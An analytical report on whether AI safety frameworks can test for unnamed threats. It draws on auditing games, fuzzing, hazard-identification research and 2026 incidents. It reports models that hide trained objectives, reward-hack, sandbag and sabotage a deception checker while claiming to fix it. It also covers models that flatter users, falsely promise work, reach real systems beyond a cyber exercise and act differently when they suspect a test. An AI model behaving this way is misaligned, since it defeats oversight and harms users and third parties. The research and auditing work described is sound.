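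In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A novice faces this problem when playing a strong chess program. Usually, the cause is that the agent is more intelligent. Anyone who could predict every move the chess computer Deep Blue would make could play at least as well by making those moves. This is similar to Popper's argument, but about a better player rather than a future scientist. Yudkowsky adds that an AI less competent than people overall can also surprise them if it searches among possibilities they find hard to handle.

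In a stronger version of the argument, the agent uses facts that people do not know. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. According to *Strong uncontainability*, which uses a similar example, even an exact blueprint would not help, because the person would not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. Unlike the other arguments, this one implies that if an AI model could find dangers of this kind, a panel of experts might read a correct threat model and reject it as implausible.

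The problem is less severe where people understand the subject well or the options are few. No amount of intelligence will beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and chemists can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Such confidence is much harder to justify for human psychology, since people keep discovering surprising ways to manipulate one another. It is also uncertain how far developers can narrow a model's options by isolating it. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether anyone could justify even 80% confidence that an isolated AI was contained.

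The computer scientist Yampolskiy counts cognitive uncontainability among the impossibility results in AI safety, which are proofs or arguments that some task cannot be done. He defines it as the inability to predict an AI precisely and consistently, but much useful prediction is neither precise nor consistent. A chess novice playing a strong program cannot list its moves but can be almost certain of losing, and equally certain that the program will not physically knock over the board. Likewise, assessors may be able to judge that a model would win a contest with its operators, or that it lacks access to some piece of equipment, without knowing what it would try.

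The argument is weakest for the most common case in safety frameworks, in which a novice uses a model to follow a known recipe. Specialists understand that task better than the novice does, and the model does not have to invent anything.

### Threats that are dangerous to describe

Some threats are missing from published lists because the people who know about them keep quiet. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, such as using fission in a bomb. Someone with the right preparation might need only the idea to work out the rest.

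Even published facts can become more dangerous when people draw attention to them. An attacker has many ways to do harm and has to search for the most effective, so defenders who discuss their worst vulnerabilities in public do part of that search for him. Threat modelling has the same problem, because the details that make a threat model more useful to testers also make it more dangerous to publish.

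Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. In Bostrom's hypothetical in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Bostrom still hopes that studying risks reduces them on balance.

As a result, the public list will be incomplete, though a small group with the right clearances could still have a complete one. Outsiders will have trouble checking that private list. Someone who finds a threat missing from a developer's framework cannot tell whether the staff overlooked it or decided not to mention it.

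### The demand for an estimate of total risk

In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, set out what they think developers should do about the gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published the essay as its authors' own opinion. They compare AI development to walking into a minefield, where people have three tasks:

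- avoid the mines they can detect
- get better at detecting mines
- avoid stepping on mines they cannot yet detect

A review of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI found that most attempted the first task and some made progress on the second, but the third was largely absent. People can reduce the danger from undetectable mines without knowing where they are, by taking fewer steps, wearing protection or staying out of the field.

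Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk of their approach before and after safeguards, including the risk from pathways nobody has anticipated. They also want developers to say how much remaining risk they would accept, and to halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. The estimate for unanticipated pathways could be as simple as a 5% chance of catastrophe.

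Their best-known example is super-persuasion. Anthropic's March 2025 policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the ability well enough. The same policy promised a compelling case that Anthropic was not ignoring any threat model that carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues call super-persuasion an obvious counterexample to that promise. They would have accepted an argument that the risk was below some stated figure, but they reject Anthropic's lack of understanding as a justification.

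This is a fair criticism of the policy, but super-persuasion was a specified threat, since Anthropic had named it and was consulting experts about it. The example is evidence that developers leave out threats they find hard to measure, which they could correct without being able to predict threats no one has specified.

A less prominent criticism is more relevant to threats nobody has named. Anthropic promised that no single omitted threat model would carry substantial risk, which is weaker than promising that their combined risk would not be substantial. If, hypothetically, there were a hundred omitted threats, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

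Putting a number on the risk is difficult because probabilities need a list of possible outcomes, as an article in Scientific American illustrates with a coin toss. Collman and colleagues think a rough guess is still much better than none, because a 20% chance of disaster has very different practical implications from a 2% or 0.2% chance. They are right that a published guess would let outsiders see what a company believes and argue with it. But a rule that halts development above a fixed probability would depend heavily on who makes the guess.

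At least three of the five frameworks have changed since the review. Collman and colleagues read OpenAI's 2023 version and praised its promise to look for unknown unknowns, but objected that it dealt with new threats only "as they emerge". OpenAI has since dropped that promise, so the praise is out of date and the objection is stronger. However, persuasion is again one of the company's risk categories.

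Anthropic has also rewritten its policy, and now acknowledges that its case about misalignment depends on its threat modelling being sufficient. This partly meets what Collman and colleagues asked for, because readers can see the assumption and challenge it, but the company still gives no overall probability. Meta's new framework starts from particular catastrophes and the routes to them, as before, so the complaint that Meta ignores any harm without an identified pathway still largely applies.

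### Going on or stopping

Even if the list of threats will never be complete, people can still learn something about what is missing from it. Collman and colleagues point out that a model's abilities tend to improve together, so one that crosses several known thresholds has probably become more dangerous in ways nobody has listed. They also name three abilities that could each be enough to engineer a pathogen: practical knowledge of biology, skill at learning new things, and skill at planning and delegating. A tester who measures the last two also learns something about many other harms, including some with no threat model.

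People draw widely different conclusions from the remaining gap. Gekker and colleagues accept it and rely on revising the list over time. Stanford takes a comparable position on science. He would let scientists keep using their best theories but wants them to stop believing that the theories are literally true. A developer could likewise treat its list of threats as a tool that works well enough for now.

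Collman and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They note that society took more than fifty years to go from mass-produced cars to the three-point seat belt. The delay did great harm, but society could survive it because car crashes do not end civilisation. They believe that AI could kill everyone, so developers might never get the chance to revise the list after the first serious omission. They also doubt that any lab could now design adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people).

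Advocates and critics of precaution both accept that the list is incomplete, so its incompleteness cannot settle their dispute. Those who want to go on have to argue that the first unforeseen failures will probably be small enough to learn from, while those who want to stop have to argue that they may not be, usually by describing at least one class of disaster, such as a model that escapes human control.

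## Whether a test needs a named harm or only a way to recognise harm

Software testers have worked without threat models for decades. They rely on a harm criterion, a rule for recognising a bad outcome whatever its cause. This counts against the argument that nobody can test for a risk without a threat model, because the argument depends on the assumption that testers need one to tell a bad result from a good one.

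Fuzzing, the random-input testing to which Böhme applied the Good-Turing estimate, began with an observation made during a storm. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recall that one of them was working from home over a telephone line when the rain added stray characters to his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed standard programs. The three then wrote a program to generate random characters and fed its output to 88 utilities, such as text editors and mail programs, on several versions of the UNIX operating system. Between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the version.

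Miller and colleagues had not predicted any of these faults. They counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct. One fault came from the same programming habit that the 1988 Internet worm had exploited to break into computers, so a test designed without an attacker in mind found a likely security hole.

The test here fed programs random characters and passed any that didn't crash. Neither the input nor the pass criterion came from a threat model, so the assumption that a test needs one is false for ordinary software. But crashes are unusually convenient to test for, because a computer can detect one within seconds and a crash on a test machine harms nobody. Whether the assumption holds for frontier AI depends on which harms can be detected almost as quickly and safely.

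### Auditing games

The most direct evidence comes from auditing games, in which one group gives a model a secret flaw and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The objective involved reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training in ways the developers did not intend. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

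So people can find a problem that nobody has described to them. But four teams and one model are a small sample, and players can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, avoided this problem by replacing the people with AI agents, which can start afresh every time. Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Bricken and colleagues had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new game.

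A second agent is closer to fuzzing. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for any kind of worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produces many suspicious transcripts, which a person has to read.

AuditBench is a much larger set of games. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, and then to not admit to it. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Another has a subtle preference for Russia's interests when it discusses policy. An AI agent questions each model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right. The agent ran 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

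Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58%. That tool has a helper model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continues as plain text. Results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. For models that learned it from documents describing it and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. For models that learned it from example conversations and received the stronger kind, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

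One of the failures involved a model that becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. An automated report plainly described this rising enthusiasm, but the agents that read the report mistook the behaviour for flattery and gave the wrong answer. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right hypothesis is hard. This partly supports people who want a threat model first, because a tester can have the evidence and still not know what it is evidence of.

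These success rates may understate what auditors can do, because some models may have had little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. The main AuditBench results come from a larger base model, so the problem may be less serious there.

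### A game with innocent models

In most of these games, the auditors know that the model has a flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) instead mixed two harmless versions of a Claude model with three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. For each audit, an automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, with the settings Anthropic would use before a real release. A researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs, and got all five right.

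The automated agent alone would have exposed only one of the three. Its reports on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent averaged its scores and wrote an overall summary. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the worst-scoring conversations. In one, a user asks a model to repair a crashing program that checks other models' output for deception. The model deletes the program's entire list of warning signs and reports that it has fixed the fault.

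The researcher knew that the game was about sabotage, so the harm was not wholly unnamed. However, one of the most useful scores was for "unprompted bizarre behaviour", which mentions no particular harm. The conversations that scored highest on it included many examples of sabotage. Among audits of language models, this score is about the closest equivalent to a crash. It is more ambiguous than a crash, though, because the harmless models also behaved oddly, which led the auditor to give them some chance of being saboteurs.

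Knowing the harm in advance does not guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) told their auditors exactly what to look for, but the auditors correctly classified only one of five models at first and two of five with more tools.

### Models that write the tests

An auditor looks for bad behaviour, but an open-ended search can also look for abilities. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, make one model the "scientist" and another the "subject", and repeat the following steps:

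1. The scientist looks at a random selection of the tasks found so far.
2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes the code to run and score them.
3. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to its nearest neighbours in the collection.
4. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. Consistent success goes down as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles. They obtained 1,330 new tasks from 5,000 proposals, and each new task cost roughly ten cents. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence in the right order. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores mostly matched human judgement.

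About 27% of all proposals were new, and the rate was still around 20% near the end of the run. By the reasoning behind Good-Turing estimates, this suggests that the search was far from complete, although that reasoning assumes random draws and the scientist chose its tasks deliberately.

The method can find an ability that nobody had listed, but it only checks whether the subject completes the task, and success at a task isn't a harm. Someone still has to work out whether an unexpected ability, such as predicting crowds, could help anyone do damage. The automatic scoring was also least reliable on the tasks people rated as very difficult, and a dangerous new ability would probably involve tasks of this kind. So this kind of search works better as a source of ideas for threat models than as a test for harm.

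### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The standard tests mostly gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before release, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

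OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. When good test results conflicted with a few people's unease about the update, the company went with the results and released it. It now calls that the wrong decision. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

Both sides can cite this case. Sycophancy was a specified threat, since OpenAI's staff had discussed it for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Someone who thinks a test needs a named harm can therefore argue that a proper test for sycophancy would have caught the problem, and OpenAI did add one. But the testers correctly noticed a problem without that test, though they couldn't say exactly what it was and none of the measurements had shown it.

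The testers' warning failed because OpenAI had no rule for acting on it. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the numbers look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users volunteer for an early trial. OpenAI can hold back an update without a theory of the harm, just as it can pause a training run without one, but the promise will be hard to keep if testers often feel uneasy about harmless updates. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens, so it is difficult to know how much weight testers' unease deserves.

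### Searching records of real use

A developer can also look for harms in how people use a model. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups millions of conversations with Claude by similarity while protecting users' privacy. The groups come from the conversations themselves, so nobody has to list possible misuses first. The grouping revealed new forms of coordinated misuse, such as several accounts generating spam automatically. A reviewer reading one conversation at a time could easily miss this because the pattern is visible only across accounts. Anthropic also uses the system to watch for unknown unknowns at uncertain times, such as before a major election.

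Grouping shows what is common or unusual, but someone still has to judge which groups are harmful. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes judging harm by whether the user's mood gets worse. AI judges look for conversations where this happens, then try to work out whether the model caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the model repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver by set times, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, the model wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted far more data than the user wanted.

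This criterion misses harm that the user enjoys. Many people liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, and a criminal who gets good help has no reason to be upset. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for help with a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because it classified the pleas in the message as signs of the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

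Both methods find a harm only after people have encountered it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, look for harms before release. They take real conversations with an older model, remove its last answer, and have the new model write a new one. An automated auditor then searches the results for misbehaviour that isn't on any list. In a retrospective trial, this would have exposed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI released the model.

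Finding a behaviour is easier than predicting how common it will be. For the later GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers could probably reduce. A bigger limitation is that the conversations are from users of the previous model. If a new model can do something no earlier one could, few users will have asked for it in the old conversations.

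### Surprises in 2026

Twice in 2026, people discovered unexpected model behaviour by watching models at work rather than by testing for it. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for very long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. Staff recognised the failures without having predicted them, but only once the model was doing real work.

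The other surprise came when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The Institute had designed the test to measure skill, but it also learned about the model's conduct.

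A harm that somebody could recognise may still go unnoticed for months. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had left out some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Nobody had noticed it for seven months, although anyone who checked the transcript for access to real systems could have seen it. Anthropic then ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the filter picked out, and found no other incidents as serious.

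### Planted answers and suspected tests

One objection to the auditing games is that the auditors usually know there is a planted flaw and can stop once they find it. The auditor of a real model does not know whether it has any flaws, or how many. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training could be spread more widely. However, training a model not to confess its flaw may make some planted flaws harder to find than natural ones.

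The objection is a good reason not to treat 58% or seven out of ten as the share of real flaws an audit would catch. It doesn't undermine the more modest conclusion that auditors can recognise behaviour they were not told to expect, because no one had planted the surprises of 2026. Bricken and colleagues' second agent also found unplanted behaviour in Claude 4 models. One example, which no threat model would have predicted, was what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards mystical and euphoric language.

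A more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which the UNIX utilities Miller tested could not do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity. Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this influence a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour gets better or worse. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount a clean audit.

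More realistic tests may help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code. The average score on their measure of how well test transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests had probably not missed much of it. But this is only one type of misbehaviour in coding tasks, and the same may not hold for a model with a strong reason to deceive its testers. Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations do better on this point, because the models suspected a test about as rarely as in real use.

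Developers already rely on this kind of evidence. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. One of its four supporting arguments is that its own assessment would probably have revealed such misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

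### Harms a transcript can show

In almost all the successful cases, the harm was visible in a transcript, the record of what a model wrote and did. Even without expecting it, a reader can see that a model has deleted a safety check, broken into a real company's system or promised work it cannot do. A tester needs some way to recognise such harms, perhaps little more than a name such as "unauthorised access", but does not need a threat model.

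Some harms are visible only across many transcripts. One spam message is only a nuisance and one flattering answer looks polite, but thousands of either can do damage, as can months of flattering conversation with one lonely person. Grouping transcripts and monitoring them over long periods can reveal these patterns, but testers have to decide in advance to look across accounts or over time.

A new physical weapon is different, because its harm appears only when someone builds or tests it. The transcript contains a design, and a reader cannot tell from the design whether it would work. Specialists who graded biology reports written with the help of Mythos 5.2 had to estimate each report's feasibility from the text, and no report scored above 3 out of 10, according to the results that Mowshowitz quotes. These graders knew what the reports were meant to achieve. A reader given an unfamiliar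 design with no stated purpose might see only unremarkable chemistry.

### What would settle the question

An experiment could settle the disagreement for harms that show in transcripts, and Williams and colleagues have made a start. Before inspecting the results, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The hypothesis covers behaviour nobody has named, but it can still be proved wrong.

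A decisive version would cover many releases by several developers. Before each release, auditors would search the new model without a list of harms and record everything they found. After the release, a separate group would search real conversations for serious misbehaviour that the auditors had missed. If the second group rarely found any, that would show that a harm criterion is enough for this class of harm. If it regularly found some, developers would have much less reason to trust a clean audit. The two groups would need different criteria, because if both relied on users' mood, both would miss another sycophantic model and their results would appear to agree.

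Even then, the limits of sampling would apply. A behaviour just below the 0.003% threshold could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a service that handles a billion conversations. That frequency may be tolerable for bad spreadsheet macros, but not for attacks on a power grid.

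## How much hazard searches miss, and whether people can tell

A clean audit or a completed HAZOP worksheet is reassuring only if such searches usually find most of the hazards, or if the searchers can judge how much they missed. Engineers have measured how much industrial teams miss and found that it is often a good deal. Psychologists have found in tests that people greatly underestimate how much a list leaves out.

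### Two teams, one system

To measure what a search misses, researchers need a more complete list to compare it with. They can get one by having two teams search the same system separately. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) could use this method because the UK Ministry of Defence was paying two rival contractors to design the same equipment for a land vehicle. Both contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and used HAZOP along with checklists and experience of similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on the early safety work.

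An independent safety auditor, rather than the contractors, matched the two lists halfway through the design phase. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, matched them again at the end.

| Hazards | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by contractor 1 | 46 | 40 |
| Listed by contractor 2 | 40 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 64 | 46 |

Halfway through, the contractors agreed on only about a third of the hazards that either had found. One team had missed something as mundane as excessive vibration, and the other had missed inadequate ventilation. By the end, each team's list contained nearly 90% of the combined total. The halfway figures include hazards from optional features that the ministry later abandoned, but without those the lists still shared only 22 of 56 hazards. Some of the improvement may also come from how the auditors matched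 entries. One contractor had listed a stressful working environment, poor training and poor manuals as separate hazards, where the other had written "human error".

The overlap between two lists also gives an estimate of what both teams missed. Biologists count wild animals in a similar way, by tagging some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. The formula is

total ≈ N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

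where N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the two lists and N₁₂ is the number of hazards on both. The halfway lists give 46 × 40 / 22, or about 84 hazards, of which 20 were on neither list. The final lists give about 47, so only one was still missing.

The second result looks better than it is, because the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 200 hazards, of which 100 are obvious and 100 obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious hazard and no chance of finding an obscure one. On average, each team lists 90 hazards and the two lists share 81, so the formula gives a total of 100, which leaves out all the obscure hazards. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias. Their two teams used the same standard and similar techniques, so they could easily have missed the same hazards.

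The contractors also disagreed about how serious the hazards were. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 they had both found. For two hazards, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Most of the large gaps came from differences between the designs, such as one design's use of more toxic materials. Even so, the share of hazards a team finds is a poor guide to the share of the risk it finds.

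### Checking searches against accidents

Comparing a hazard search with accidents is a stricter test than comparing it with another team's list, because accidents can involve hazards that neither team would have thought of. There was little research of this kind before the 1980s. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* observes that critics often called safety analyses incomplete without having a sound basis for the claim, because few people had evaluated the methods scientifically.

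Jouko Suokas did much of the early work at VTT, a Finnish state research centre. For his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, he had analysts study the same object separately, then compared their findings with those of other methods and with real accidents. According to Caseley and colleagues, of the hazards within its scope, HAZOP found 89% of those identified by any of the methods but only 71% of those in accident reports. In one of the case studies, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas thought many hazards were missed because HAZOP is more like a rule of thumb than a procedure that reliably gives the same answer.

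Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged that HAZOP and three other methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors beforehand, including 66% of the physical factors, 49% of the human ones and 33% of those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the process state were the hardest to identify. Nobody ran the methods on these plants, and a cause tends to look easier to find once an accident has revealed it, so the true figures could well be lower.

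The Process Improvement Institute reports more favourable figures, though it is a consultancy that audits HAZOPs and so has a commercial interest in them. It describes two teams that each missed 5% of the major accident scenarios the other had found. The institute thinks the bigger problem is that over 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited leave out non-continuous operation, such as starting up or shutting down a plant. A team that leaves this out can study normal operation very thoroughly and still miss a whole group of accidents.

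These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. Still, they tend to fall as the comparison gets harder. They are roughly 85% to 95% against another team's list, but 71% and 55% against accidents. A developer that checks its list of threats only against other developers' lists will probably get a result that overstates how much its list covers.

Repeating a search seems to help. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) found that teams at Indonesian oil and gas facilities tended to identify more safeguards when they revisited earlier studies, though the number of safeguards is only indirect evidence about hazards.

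There is less evidence on STPA. Its inventors claim that it finds more causes than older methods, but this is still disputed. In a review for VTT, Teikari (2014) used case examples to compare it with HAZOP, fault trees and a method that studies how components fail, and considered how each would suit control systems in nuclear plants. Teikari describes STPA as a very different approach, designed for complex modern systems. That is a good reason to try it on AI, but measuring how much it misses would require separate teams to apply STPA and HAZOP to the same system, preferably one with an accident record that neither team has seen.

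### The Browns Ferry fire

In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five of a reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The cables for the separate safety systems ran too close together, so the fire could reach all of them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) cite the fire in *Facts vs. Fears* as an example of experts failing to anticipate a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several systems that engineers had designed to be independent.

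If each cooling system had a 1 in 100 chance (an invented figure) of failing when needed, and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 10 billion times. An analyst could estimate each system's reliability correctly and still be wrong about the chance of all five failing together, because the danger came from where the cables were.

Slovic and colleagues do not name a risk analysis that left out the fire. The case is therefore good evidence that the plant's designers had missed this route to disaster, but it does not show that a HAZOP would have missed it too.

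### The car that would not start

An incomplete list is less dangerous if its users know roughly how much it leaves out. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people can tell, using a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief. A seventh category covered all other problems.

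The researchers showed the full tree to 93 students. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel system and engine. The researchers told everyone that the categories probably did not cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused.

Students who allowed properly for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the mean answers in per cent, with a dash for each removed branch.

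| Category | Students, full tree (93) | Students, first pruned tree (29) | Students, second pruned tree (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, first pruned tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
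| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| What "other" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

The students' figure for "other" should have been six times as high with the first pruned tree as with the full tree, but it less than doubled. The missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points. The students moved only about six of these to "other" and gave the rest to the branches they could still see.

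The researchers got the same result in a second study, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. If developers estimate their total risk, as has been proposed, a short list of threats may therefore lower that estimate as well as their estimate of what the list is missing.

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. Still, the mechanics' figure for "other" was only half what it should have been, and the comparison is rough because their two groups had only 13 and 16 people.

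The experiment tested whether people's answers were consistent, not whether they were right. The "should have been" figures come from the answers of people who saw the full tree, and nobody checked them against records of real breakdowns. The full tree may also have led people to overestimate the branches it named, in which case the correct figure for "other" would lie between the two sets of answers.

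### Why people underestimate "other"

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people underestimate "other" mainly because they find it harder to think of problems when the tree does not prompt them. Uncertainty about which category a problem belonged in added to the underestimation. Russo and Kolzow also tested whether people assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes, which would make it reasonable to put little in "other". They changed how credible the tree's cover story was, and could not attribute any of the underestimation to credibility.

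In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than those who knew less, but they still did not fully allow for the missing branches. In another experiment in the same paper, people who came up with more reasons for failure put a smaller share in "other" than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of many reasons was difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few were left. A developer that asks its staff for ten threats missing from its framework might therefore make them more confident in the framework, because the last few would be hard to think of.

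The psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Splitting a possibility into its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, makes it seem more likely, and splitting up its alternatives makes it seem less likely. The description "some other threat" lists almost none of its parts, while specialists have described the alternatives in detail.

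Later studies mostly support this account. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) describes the unpacking effect as robust and reports finding it again in people's estimates of carbon emissions from travel. But Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared general descriptions with unpacked versions of the same events and did not find the effect that support theory predicts. They suspected that people interpret a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members, so the effect may depend heavily on which examples someone unpacks.

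Ding and Feldman (2025) tested a related effect, partition dependence, in which the probabilities people assign depend on how the possibilities are divided up. They repeated four experiments from 2003 with 603 American participants. According to Peer Community In, a review service run by researchers, they reproduced the effect in most scenarios, though it was weaker than in the original studies.

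Assessors could split "other" into parts and estimate separately the chance of a missed threat from a new ability, from a new group of users and from several models acting together. This would probably raise their total, but nobody knows whether the new total would be too low or too high. It could be too high because discussing a danger can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Slovic and colleagues describe how scientists who publicly raised hypothetical dangers of genetic engineering came to regret it for this reason. People can therefore overestimate a named threat while underestimating the unnamed ones.

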